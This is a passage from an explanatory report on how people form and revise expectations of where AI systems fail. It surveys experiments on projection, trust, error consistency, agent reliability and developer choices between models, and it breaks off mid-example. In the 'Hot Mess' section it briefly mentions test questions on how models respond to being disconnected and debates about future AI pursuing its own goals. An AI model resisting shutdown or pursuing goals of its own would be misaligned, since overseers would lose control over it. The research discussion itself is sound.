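One such belief is that whatever is hard for people is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. In their model, a person judging a problem-solver assumes it has a single level of ability, and that its chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the problem. She therefore learns more about its ability from a failure on an easy problem than from a failure on a hard one. Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20%. The weak student is ten times as likely to get an easy problem wrong (20% against 2%), but only twice as likely to get a hard one wrong (80% against 40%). For successes, she learns more from hard problems.

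This is a sensible way to judge students, but it becomes projection when she applies the human scale of difficulty to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty she imagines for the AI as λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A, where δ_H is the problem's difficulty for people, δ_A its difficulty for the AI, and λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection).

They tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems. It missed roughly a fifth at every level of difficulty, so its success had almost nothing to do with how hard people found a problem. Errors like these seem random to a user who looks only at how hard a problem is.

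In the experiment, 911 people forecast ChatGPT's chance of solving various problems, and 222 others forecast the chance for a randomly chosen person. They tried each problem themselves first. The average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right, but forecasts fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, although ChatGPT was about equally reliable on both. People estimated its overall error rate well but had a poor idea of which problems it would get wrong. Under the payoffs of the 2019 game, accepting advice makes sense only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, so they would have accepted ChatGPT's answers to easy problems and overridden its answers to hard ones.

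Forecasts for ChatGPT fell by 3.2 points for every 10 points of added difficulty, about half as steeply as forecasts for people. Participants who were most optimistic about other people's maths gave forecasts that fell by a similar amount, 3.5 points. Part of the gentler slope for ChatGPT may therefore come from a belief that machines are good at maths in general, even if participants assumed that what is hard for people is also hard for ChatGPT.

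Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one other problem and revised their forecast for a hard problem. A success raised the forecast more if the solved problem was hard (by 1.6 points more for every 10 points of difficulty), and a failure lowered it more if the failed problem was easy (by 0.8 points more for every 10). Both effects were significant. If a model's errors are unrelated to how hard people find a problem, the difficulty of the problem they saw should not affect their forecast.

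Without data, it was reasonable to expect ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems. The expectation was wrong because this model's errors didn't increase with difficulty, though Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim this is true of language models in general. Their findings about people don't depend on the model's age, but people's expectations may change as they get used to newer models.

### After sixty decisions

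A wrong first guess matters less if experience corrects it. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 maths problems. Participants assigned each problem to a person or to the AI, then saw whether their pick had solved it before moving to the next. A coloured border marked 30 problems as grade-school level and 30 as high-school level. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each type. The table gives the number of right answers they could expect.

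| Final choice | Ten easier problems | Ten harder problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for both | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for both | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for easier, AI for harder | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for easier, people for harder | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Someone who projects completely can't settle on the best choice. When she sees the AI beat people on harder problems, she concludes that it is more able than they are and must beat them on easier ones too. She ends up using it for everything or for nothing. If she uses it for nothing, she also stops seeing results that might change her mind, as players did when they overrode Marvin.

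Half of the participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and "typed" its answers. The others saw a "black box", described without reference to a person. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the human-like features to encourage projection. After 60 decisions, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for both types, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was made by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

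Many people still made the wrong choice, but they weren't necessarily being stubborn, because the AI's weakness on the easier problems was hard to detect. The AI was only 12 points worse than people on these problems, so even a participant who knew the human success rate and gave the AI all 30 of them would have seen a shortfall of about 1.4 standard errors. A participant who used the AI for everything also gave up little more than one right answer in 20. Both groups had the same odds and stakes, so neither fact can explain the gap between them. The black-box group started with a lower opinion of the AI, but when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for starting beliefs, the gap in full adoption stayed at about 20 points.

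The evidence for the improvement in best choices is weaker. It comes from a second sample of 117 people and was barely significant (p = 0.046). In a first sample of 309, the black-box framing also reduced full adoption but didn't increase best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, since nobody had asked them to solve any. For the second sample, they added the labels "grade school" and "high school".

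### Strange mistakes in parenting advice

Besides difficulty, people judge an AI's mistakes by whether a person might have made them. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org, answers questions about pregnancy and small children, and it sometimes answers the wrong question. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to fit the seat doesn't help her, but a person might have misread the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally unhelpful but much stranger, because a person would be unlikely to make that mistake.

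Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked Dewey, a parenting chatbot, the same question in different words. Parents had rated the two answers equally useless, but one much less reasonable than the other. The researchers showed the reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expecting parents and the unreasonable ones to 454 others. Belief in Dewey's performance dropped 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes, and trust dropped 75% more. When participants were offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Later, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) used Dewey, compared with 1.3% of the second (about six).

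Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so their different opinions of it can't both have been accurate. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strange mistakes misled people, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. But if chatbots that make such mistakes are usually less useful, a parent who knows nothing else about Dewey might be right to take the baby-food answer as the worse sign. An experiment with one chatbot can't show whether such chatbots are usually less useful. It does show that people's trust depends on the kind of mistakes they see as well as the number, and that a few odd ones can drive users away before they learn where the system is reliable.

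### From one answer to the next

To learn an error boundary, a user must decide which other questions a mistake bears on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They use the term "human generalisation function" for how people who see a model get one question right or wrong predict how it will do on another. They collected about 19,000 such predictions across 79 tasks and found them regular enough for a program to forecast.

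According to Dreyfuss and Raux's summary of the findings, people drew conclusions about physics from a model's answers in maths, but drew none about literature. They suggest that people think of ability in maths and physics as closely related. A user who thinks this way will easily notice that a model is weak in a whole subject. If its failures depend on something that can occur in any subject, such as how a question is worded, she may not see that they are connected.

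Vafa and colleagues also found that when mistakes were heavily penalized, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. For example, a user with 50 arithmetic sums to do might first test two models on a calculus problem. The weaker model fails, so she does the sums herself. The stronger one succeeds, so she trusts it with the sums, and it gets 15 of them wrong. If each right answer earns 4 cents and each wrong one loses 16, she loses a dollar by using the stronger model and nothing after testing the weaker one. The more capable models in the study included GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the result may not hold for the models of 2026, but the effect could still occur wherever a model's success on one question raises people's expectations for another too much.

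### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

Researchers call an AI's competence jagged when the AI succeeds at tasks people find hard and fails at some they find easy. If projection is common, errors on easy tasks should discourage users more than the same number of errors on hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

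Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. Each diagram had three to seven boxes, joined in a line or with a complication such as a fork. Before seeing each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed. It failed on one, three or five of the ten. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the rest saw it fail on the most complex. Everyone then saw a summary of the results.

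To measure reliance, the researchers had participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they wrote themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. The participant named the most she would pay, and the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than her bid, she paid it and used the tool. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of success, the attempt is worth 30 cents to her. A bid of 40 cents could leave her paying 35, which is too much, while a bid of 20 could make her miss a good deal at 25. She does best by bidding exactly what the attempt is worth to her, so her bid shows how much she expects from the tool.

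| Errors in ten demonstrations | Mean bid | Chance of success at which the bid breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 21 cents | 42% |

Participants bid less after seeing more errors, as expected. But the success rate in the demonstrations fell by 40 points from the top row to the bottom, while the rate implied by the bids fell by only 12. Participants may have doubted their own instructions, disliked gambling, or given the demonstrations too little weight.

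Participants bid a mean of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.161). With a standard error of about one cent, the true gap could still be around three cents, which is as much as two extra errors lowered the bid. In a questionnaire, however, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be fell significantly more after errors on easy diagrams.

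The averages also can't show whether anyone learned where the tool fails. Participants bid on two easy diagrams, four middling ones and two hard ones. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on easy diagrams should bid low on the easy pair and high on the hard pair, and someone who had learned the opposite should do the reverse, but their average bids could be identical. Two people who had noticed only the number of errors could also bid the same on average. Comparing bids on the easy and hard diagrams separately would distinguish these cases.

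Participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did react to the type of error. Those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones, and 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely and had seen the same five easy errors. Anthis and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but they corrected for the number of comparisons they made. One explanation is that people who follow AI have already heard that it can fail at simple things, so an easy error no longer surprises them.

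The overall result seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's, but the participants had seen different evidence about the AI. The maths forecasters saw one answer and the parents saw only mistakes, so both had to guess how the AI would do in general, whereas the diagram participants saw a summary of ten attempts. People may predict an AI's performance from how hard a task is for humans mainly when they have little other evidence.

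### Fit with expectations, and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by separating two properties of an AI's pattern of failures. Alignment is how well the pattern fits what the user expected beforehand, and clarity is how certain she is about what the tool can and can't do. A pattern that fits her expectations becomes clear after a few examples, but one that doesn't can also become clear if she has enough experience or if it is easy to notice. For example, a calculator does arithmetic faultlessly and can't hold a conversation, so nobody expects it to behave like a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it does.

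In the diagram experiment, both patterns were easy to notice because the tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and participants saw the diagrams in increasing or decreasing order of complexity. If people care about how clear a pattern is, the two groups should have bid about the same, and they did. But the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

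The April 2026 paper proposes a follow-up experiment in which the errors are hard to make sense of, either because they depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a label, or because they are random. It predicts that such errors would reduce reliance more than errors that don't fit people's expectations. Some participants could also be told the pattern. The follow-up would introduce noise like that in the 2019 experiments into a task where people have expectations. The paper's own experiment did not test random errors.

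### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

The largest of these experiments is about predicting what an algorithm does rather than where it errs. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions.

- It is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind. "Most liked first" does on social media, and "most commas first" doesn't.
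- It is compact if a person can hold what it does as one idea. Toxicity is one idea, while a mixture of likes, toxicity and recency is several.
- It is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. A classifier that often misjudges which posts are caring fails this condition, and so does a ranking with random changes.

To test this, they assigned each of 1,250 people one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. Each participant studied a feed with the highest-ranked posts at the top and the lowest-ranked at the bottom, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, ten times with feedback and 30 times without. Random guessing would be right half the time.

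Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other 20. Even the least predictable of the five, at 79.6%, was more predictable than the best of the others, at 61.6%. In the statistical model, meeting only one or two conditions gave no significant benefit.

Participants had trouble working out the algorithm, but applying it was easy once they understood it. Those who described it perfectly were right 97.5% of the time. Of the 133 people whose descriptions matched well, only eight had an algorithm that failed a condition. Many of the others relied on what they knew about social media. When likes, views and replies did not affect the ranking, 44% still thought they did.

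The "if and only if" is stronger than the evidence. Popowski and colleagues decided which algorithms met which conditions, and some of these were close calls. They class "achievement" as an idea that comes to mind on social media and "time" as one that doesn't. In an earlier version of the study, participants predicted a ranking by likes divided by views better than the theory allows. The researchers traced this to chance correlations with features that participants were using instead. A further study supported this explanation, because accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts without those correlations. They then left that algorithm out of the main study, partly because a formula with two features was a borderline case of compactness. The main study therefore compares clear cases and provides little evidence about borderline ones.

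### Compactness and parsimony

Compactness is similar to parsimony, but it depends on both the rule and the ideas a person already treats as units. Defining "well written" in terms of words and punctuation would take pages, yet readers treat being well written as a single idea. Popowski and colleagues suggest measuring compactness by minimum description length, the same principle that Fass and Feldman used for irregular categories. The length would have to be measured in the user's own vocabulary.

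| Posts ranked higher | Rule in the 2019 style | Condition it fails | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with most likes | Short | None | About 80% or more |
| Those that are most toxic | Very long (a neural network decides) | None | About 80% or more |
| Those with most odd digits in their counts of likes, views and so on | Short | Available | 60% or less |
| Well-written ones if popular, badly written ones if not | Two conjunctions of two literals | Compact | 60% or less |
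| Those with most likes, with random changes | Short, with noise | Aligned | Slightly over 60% |

The odd-digits rule closely resembles the rule about an odd number of Marines, and people did badly with both. Popular posts that are well written and unpopular posts that are badly written form a type II category in the scheme of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, in which neither feature helps on its own. Another of the four algorithms that failed only on compactness also reverses its ranking halfway. Learning half of a reversing rule is no use, unlike learning half of a rule such as "red squares or small circles". These algorithms may therefore make non-compact rules look harder to learn than most of them are.

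An algorithm can fail the third condition because its output is partly random or because the user means something different by "caring". The 2019 study kept these causes apart and counted only randomness as stochasticity. Random changes also limit the score that anyone can get. If they reversed a quarter of the pairs, a participant who knew the rule perfectly would be right 75% of the time. The low scores for noisy rankings therefore reflect both failure to learn the rule and errors that nobody could have predicted.

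Participants were also learning a decision boundary rather than an error boundary, and Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that their theory would need to be extended to cover the prediction of errors. The theory applies directly when users can judge the right answer themselves, because they can then work out the errors from the output.

### Does simplicity matter more than fit?

People didn't learn to predict the odd-digits and comma rankings, though these are among the simplest in the study, and the StarCraft players didn't discover the rule about Marines. This suggests that simplicity isn't what matters most. The benefit of short rules in the 2019 experiments probably depended on features that players could see at a glance and had no views about.

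An AI's errors can also be hard to learn when it relies on factors people expect. People look for popularity and writing quality in a feed, but participants had to guess when the two were combined in an unexpected way. Errors that don't fit expectations can also do less harm than projection suggests. Most of the black-box group learned to use the AI only for the harder problems, and errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by two cents at most.

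A third possibility is that each can make up for the other. Popowski and colleagues' results seem to rule this out, since an algorithm that failed one condition was nearly as unpredictable as one that failed all three. But their participants had only one session of about 20 minutes, with ten rounds of feedback. Someone who doesn't think of commas in that time can't benefit from the rule's simplicity. Over months she might discover the rule or hear about it from another user, and its simplicity would then help her. Participants who had the right rule scored almost perfectly, which suggests that many of the others would have needed only a sentence stating it.

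So it is easier to teach users an unexpected rule than a complicated one, provided that somebody knows the rule and users believe it. "It ranks by commas" is easy to explain, while a rule with eight unrelated parts is hard to explain even if every part is familiar. A rule that is simple and matches users' expectations still doesn't make up for randomness, because a user who knows the rule perfectly can't tell which cases will break it.

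## How regular the errors of current AI systems are

Bansal and colleagues decided in advance how often Marvin would depart from its failure rule, but nobody sets that rate for a deployed language model. If the model answers a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, the user can't tell whether the cause was chance or something she overlooked.

### Why the same request can get different answers

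A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers call this sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how random it is.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why they don't always. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer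 may then differ.

A model's answer can also change because the wording of the request changed. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing to a customer, but they are different inputs, and a model may handle one and fail on the other. Such a failure could be perfectly regular and still look random, because people rarely word a request exactly the same way twice.

Finally, the model's input may differ from what the user sees. For example, a company may add instructions before her message. In an older example, from 2024, people shared many cases of chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A common explanation was that the models received tokens rather than single letters, so the spelling on the user's screen wasn't directly in their input. These cases are no guide to current models, but they show that a bizarre error can have a regular cause.

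| Source of variation | Does the failure repeat on an identical input? |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Not necessarily |
| Rounding and server load | Not necessarily, even at a temperature of zero |
| Wording | Yes, if nothing else varies |
| Features the user can't see | Yes, while those features stay the same |

All four will look random to a user who notices only what kind of request she made. A developer can partly separate them by submitting one input many times and then changing only its wording.

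### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same questions many times to find out whether models repeat their mistakes. They split the error on each question into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which doesn't:

Error = Bias² + Variance

The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance summed over a set of questions and divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model's errors are the same in every run, and 1 means they are all inconsistent.

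The paper calculates this in several ways. The easiest to do by hand uses the Brier score, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one when the model picks a single option. Suppose the right answer to a question is A.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
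| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The model that is right nine times in ten has the highest error-incoherence because the measure describes the make-up of the errors, not how many there are. The bottom row shows that variance also differs from stochasticity. The model in that row never gets the question right, so a user could safely override it every time, but a third of its error counts as variance because its wrong answers differ from one another.

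Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were frontier reasoning models in summer 2025. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They ran each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten different sets of example questions before the real one and ran each version three times. The variance on those two tests therefore includes the effect of changing the examples, and some of it might disappear if a user sent exactly the same text each time.

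### Longer reasoning and larger models

Across the multiple-choice, coding and safety tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. The researchers call this their most robust finding. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than that question's median had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same. The researchers report the sizes of these effects mainly in charts.

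More reasoning doesn't always go with more variance. A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs. That difference may arise because a model reasons longer when it has already run into difficulty.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but error-incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy, and the Llama 3 models didn't follow it. In a separate test, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a curve step by step. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance.

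Averaging several answers reduces variance directly. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias didn't change. For the model in the table that answers A and B equally often, averaging ten answers would reduce the variance from 0.5 to 0.05 but leave the squared bias at 0.5. The averaged output would be nearly the same each time, split about evenly between A and B.

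### Consistent errors without a simple rule

Suppose one model fails the same 20 questions out of 100 in every run, and a second has a 20% chance of failing each question. Both are 80% accurate on average. If each model gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails a given question, error-incoherence is 0 for the first model and 0.8 for the second.

The consistent model's 20 failures could be all the geometry questions, or they could have nothing in common. Its bias would be the same either way, because the measure only compares a model's answers to the same question. If the failures have nothing in common, knowing all 20 doesn't help a user predict whether the model will fail on question 101. High bias therefore shows that a model repeats its errors, but it doesn't show that a simple rule separates them from its correct answers.

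High variance doesn't rule out a simple boundary either. If a model were always right on short questions and right half the time on long ones, "long question" would be a failure rule with one literal and one-sided noise. In the GPQA results, accuracy was lower on questions that took more reasoning, so a user who can see how long a model has worked may have a simple, though unreliable, warning sign.

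### Criticism of the measure

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the technical definition of "incoherence" is uninteresting, and that the “Hot Mess” paper and its publicity conflate it with the word's ordinary meaning. A model that answered B to every question would have an error-incoherence of 0, though few people would call that coherent thinking. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the “Hot Mess” paper, replied that he expects simple definitions and measured trends to predict the errors of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

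The wording has since become narrower. The abstract in the ICLR 2026 conference listing uses "incoherence" where the current paper uses "error-incoherence", and *From drift to hot mess failures* reports that the author has suggested a label closer to "cross-sample error-consistency". This dispute matters most for claims about whether future AI will pursue its own goals. The narrow meaning is enough for asking whether an AI's mistakes repeat.

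Other objections affect that use too. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single number combines failures with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could explain the results. Mistakes in the answer keys could do so, since Hägele and colleagues assume there are none. If a key lists A but the right answer is B, a good model will answer B every time and appear to have pure bias. Such cases would make up more of the total error on easy questions, where models make few real mistakes, so errors there would look more consistent. Faulty keys couldn't easily explain a difference between short and long runs of the same question, because both would be graded against the same key.

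### Agents that attempt the same task five times

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently agents succeed, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks (GAIA) and 26 customer service tasks (τ-bench), each five times.

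If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four of either score 0.36, and three of either score 0.04. An agent whose success was decided by a coin toss would average 0.2. Unlike error-incoherence, this measure depends only on whether the agent succeeded, which is what an error boundary records. An agent that always fails at a task counts as fully consistent, and its user can learn to do that task herself instead of delegating it.

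Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and even the newest didn't reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. An earlier version of the paper contained a mistake in the consistency calculation, so numbers from that version may be wrong.

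Inconsistency of this kind is easy to miss in an average success rate. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on every task. Over five attempts at each task, it would succeed at least once on 99.8% of tasks but every time on only 17%. If it instead always succeeded on 70% of tasks and always failed on the rest, both figures would be 70%.

The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove sampling as a cause, but reasoning models don't have this setting and ran with their defaults. Web pages and simulated customers may also have varied between runs, so the agents didn't necessarily face identical inputs.

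To test how much wording matters, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Some models lost much more accuracy than others. Yet most models coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail or changed the format of their data. A user who expects technical faults to cause more errors than rewording would mispredict where these models fail.

Agents also rated their own confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings match their overall success rate better than older models' ratings did. On GAIA, however, the ratings haven't become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models they have become worse. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and rates its confidence at 70% after every one, its ratings match its success rate but don't help the user decide which results to check.

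### Known points on a rough landscape

These measurements show how often results change but not how failures are spread across tasks. Gans (2026) models that spread mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, which varies along the line like a random walk (a Brownian motion). The AI has the correct answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers between them by drawing a straight line from each known answer to the next.

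If a task lies between two neighbouring known points, at distance a from one and b from the other, its expected squared error is ab/(a + b). The error is zero at the known points and highest midway between them. In a gap of length X, the maximum is X/4 and the average is X/6.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the crossing is on the longer one, so the average span a person experiences while crossing is 6.8 metres. Treating the spans as gaps between known points gives the following errors.

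| Gap | Share of tasks | Average squared error | Squared error in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.33 | 2 |

A benchmark that gave each gap equal weight would give an average error of 0.83, while a user with tasks spread evenly along the line would face an average of 1.13. In Gans's model, using the AI is worth 1 minus the squared error divided by q, where q is the user's tolerance for error, and doing without it is worth 0. With q = 1, a user who hands over every task loses an average of 0.13 per task. A user who knows the map uses the AI throughout the short gap and within about 1.17 of either end of the long one. She hands over 43% of her tasks and gains an average of 0.24 per task, counting the tasks she keeps.

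The rule "it errs in the middle of long gaps" is short, but the user can't see where the gaps are, so she has to learn them one by one. If the AI's developer doubles the density of known points, the gaps shrink to 1 and 4 and every error halves. The user with q = 1 can then hand every task to the AI and no longer needs a map. A user who can tolerate only half as much error has the same losses and gains as the first user had before, but has twice as many gaps to learn over the same stretch of tasks.

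### How fast a user could learn the map

Gans then supposes that the user learns the map by testing the AI on tasks and checking the results. She assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability, so each test also tells her something about neighbouring tasks. If she always tests the task she is least sure about, her greatest remaining uncertainty after t tests, mₜ, satisfies

mₜ ≤ 4σ²γₜ/(t − t₀)

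Here σ² is the noise in each test, γₜ is the most information that t tests could give about the map, and t₀ is the number of tests she needs before her greatest uncertainty falls to the level of the noise. The limit applies after t₀ tests.

The information term grows faster when tasks vary in more ways. For one standard family of maps, it grows no faster than about t to the power d/(2ν + d), where d is the number of dimensions and ν measures smoothness. On a rough map with ν = ½, halving the limit takes about 4 times as many tests in one dimension, 8 times in two, and 32 times in four. A user with a narrow, repetitive job might therefore learn where an AI is reliable much sooner than someone who uses it for many kinds of tasks.

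The inequality puts an upper limit on what the user still doesn't know, so it guarantees that a systematic tester will do at least this well. It doesn't rule out faster learning, although Gans calls it a speed limit on mastery. It also assumes that the user can tolerate bad failures on the tasks she tests.

In another of his results, a user learns only from the tasks she hands over. If an update improves the AI on tasks far from any she has tried, she doesn't benefit until she tries one. Players who overrode Marvin and so never saw it succeed were in a similar position.

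These theorems follow from assumptions that real errors may not fit. Gans says he chose the random walk for its simplicity, not its realism. He adds that the learning result agrees with observed practice, where users soon find reliable prompts for structured work but struggle with open-ended tasks. That is plausible, but it doesn't test the formula. A direct test would compare how many cases people need to learn an AI's reliability when tasks vary in one, two or four ways.

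### Whether a profile could replace the map

Developers could also publish a model's strengths and weaknesses so that each user doesn't have to discover them. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a "jaggedness profile" that compares a model with people on each of a set of abilities. Each score is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, with extreme values capped. The standard deviation of these scores is the model's jaggedness index.

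The paper gives an example with two tasks but doesn't measure a full profile for any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in competition maths and −1.02 in visual puzzles, giving an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, giving an index of 0.91. A user who had learned that the older model was weak at visual puzzles would have had to revise that belief after one update.

An index of 0 means that the model is above or below people by the same amount on every task, so the index is closer to a measure of fit with expectations than of parsimony. The scores also don't show how likely an answer is to be right. The human average in the maths example was 6.24 problems out of 15, so a model half a standard deviation above it would still get nearly half the problems wrong.

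The length of a profile depends on how finely it divides up abilities. Morris and colleagues note that theories of human cognition use about ten to twenty broad categories, while one list of work activities has 232 entries and a list of occupational skills has about 14,000. A person could learn a profile of ten or twenty familiar categories, especially if she uses only a few of them. She couldn't remember a profile of 14,000 skills, though she could look up any one of them.

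A short profile helps only if reliability differs between its categories. Suppose half of a user's tasks are maths, where the model is right 95% of the time, and half are visual puzzles, where it is right 65% of the time. Under the payoffs of the 2019 game, a user who accepts every answer earns nothing on average. If she accepts only the maths answers, she earns $1.50 per hundred tasks, nearly half of the $3.20 she could earn if she knew every error in advance. If the model is right 80% of the time in both categories, the profile doesn't increase her earnings, however regular the errors within each category are. Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the one its users perceive. This would show whether users misjudge the model's reliability in whole categories, but not whether they can tell which maths problems it will get wrong.

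## Designing AI whose failures people can predict

In their 2019 study of Marvin, Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers keep error boundaries simple, make errors as regular as possible, reduce the number of features where they can, and update models without losing the successes users have learned to rely on.

The advice about features needs care, because hiding a relevant one, such as the haemoglobin trend in the earlier example, can make regular failures look random. Bansal and colleagues suggest weighing how much each extra feature improves the AI's accuracy against how much it worsens users' mental models. A developer can measure the gain in accuracy on a computer, but measuring the effect on mental models requires a study with people.

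### Choosing between two models

Developers often train several versions of a model and pick one, so the easiest way to make failures more predictable is to change how they pick. If two models are about equally accurate, Bansal and colleagues recommend the one whose errors are less random. If that model is slightly less accurate, the developer should estimate how much users would lose by trusting the more accurate one when it is wrong, and compare this loss with the difference in accuracy.

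This example compares two models using the payoffs of the 2019 game, in which people gained 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Model A is correct on 90% of cases, and its errors are random. Model B is correct on 88%. It fails only on one visible group, which makes up 12% of cases, and it gets every case in that group wrong. Neither model changes, and the mix of cases stays the same.

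| Model and user | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Earnings per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts everything | 90 | 10 | $2.00 |
| B, knows the failing group | 88 | 0 | $3.52 |
| B, overrides twice as many cases as necessary | 76 | 0 | $3.04 |
| B, knows half of the failing group | 88 | 6 | $2.56 |
| B, has noticed no pattern | 88 | 12 | $1.60 |

An error the user doesn't foresee leaves her 20 cents worse off than right advice would, because she loses 16 cents instead of gaining 4, while an error she foresees costs her only the 4 cents she would have gained. Model A therefore earns her as much as model B when its error rate is a fifth of model B's, which is an accuracy of 97.6%.

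Model B also loses its advantage if users learn too little about it. They have to override at least 21% of its failures to earn as much as they would with model A. A user who learns the whole rule at once has to do so by about the 79th case to earn more over 100 cases than with model A. Model A would also be better, even for a user who knew model B perfectly, if accepting wrong advice cost less than 0.8 cents.

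This example favours predictability because it compares completely random errors with completely regular ones. Most real models make errors that are somewhere in between, and the developer has to guess how much of the pattern users will learn. That guess is the weakest part of the calculation, because experiments so far give few figures for how quickly people learn a given rule in a real task.

### When a simpler boundary is noisier

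Bansal and colleagues concede that their first two recommendations can conflict, because making an error boundary simpler may also make it more random. For example, a developer might have to choose between two models that are each correct for 80% of patients. Model C always fails on two separate groups, each containing 10% of patients. Model D fails on 80% of one group, which contains 20% of patients, and on 5% of everyone else.

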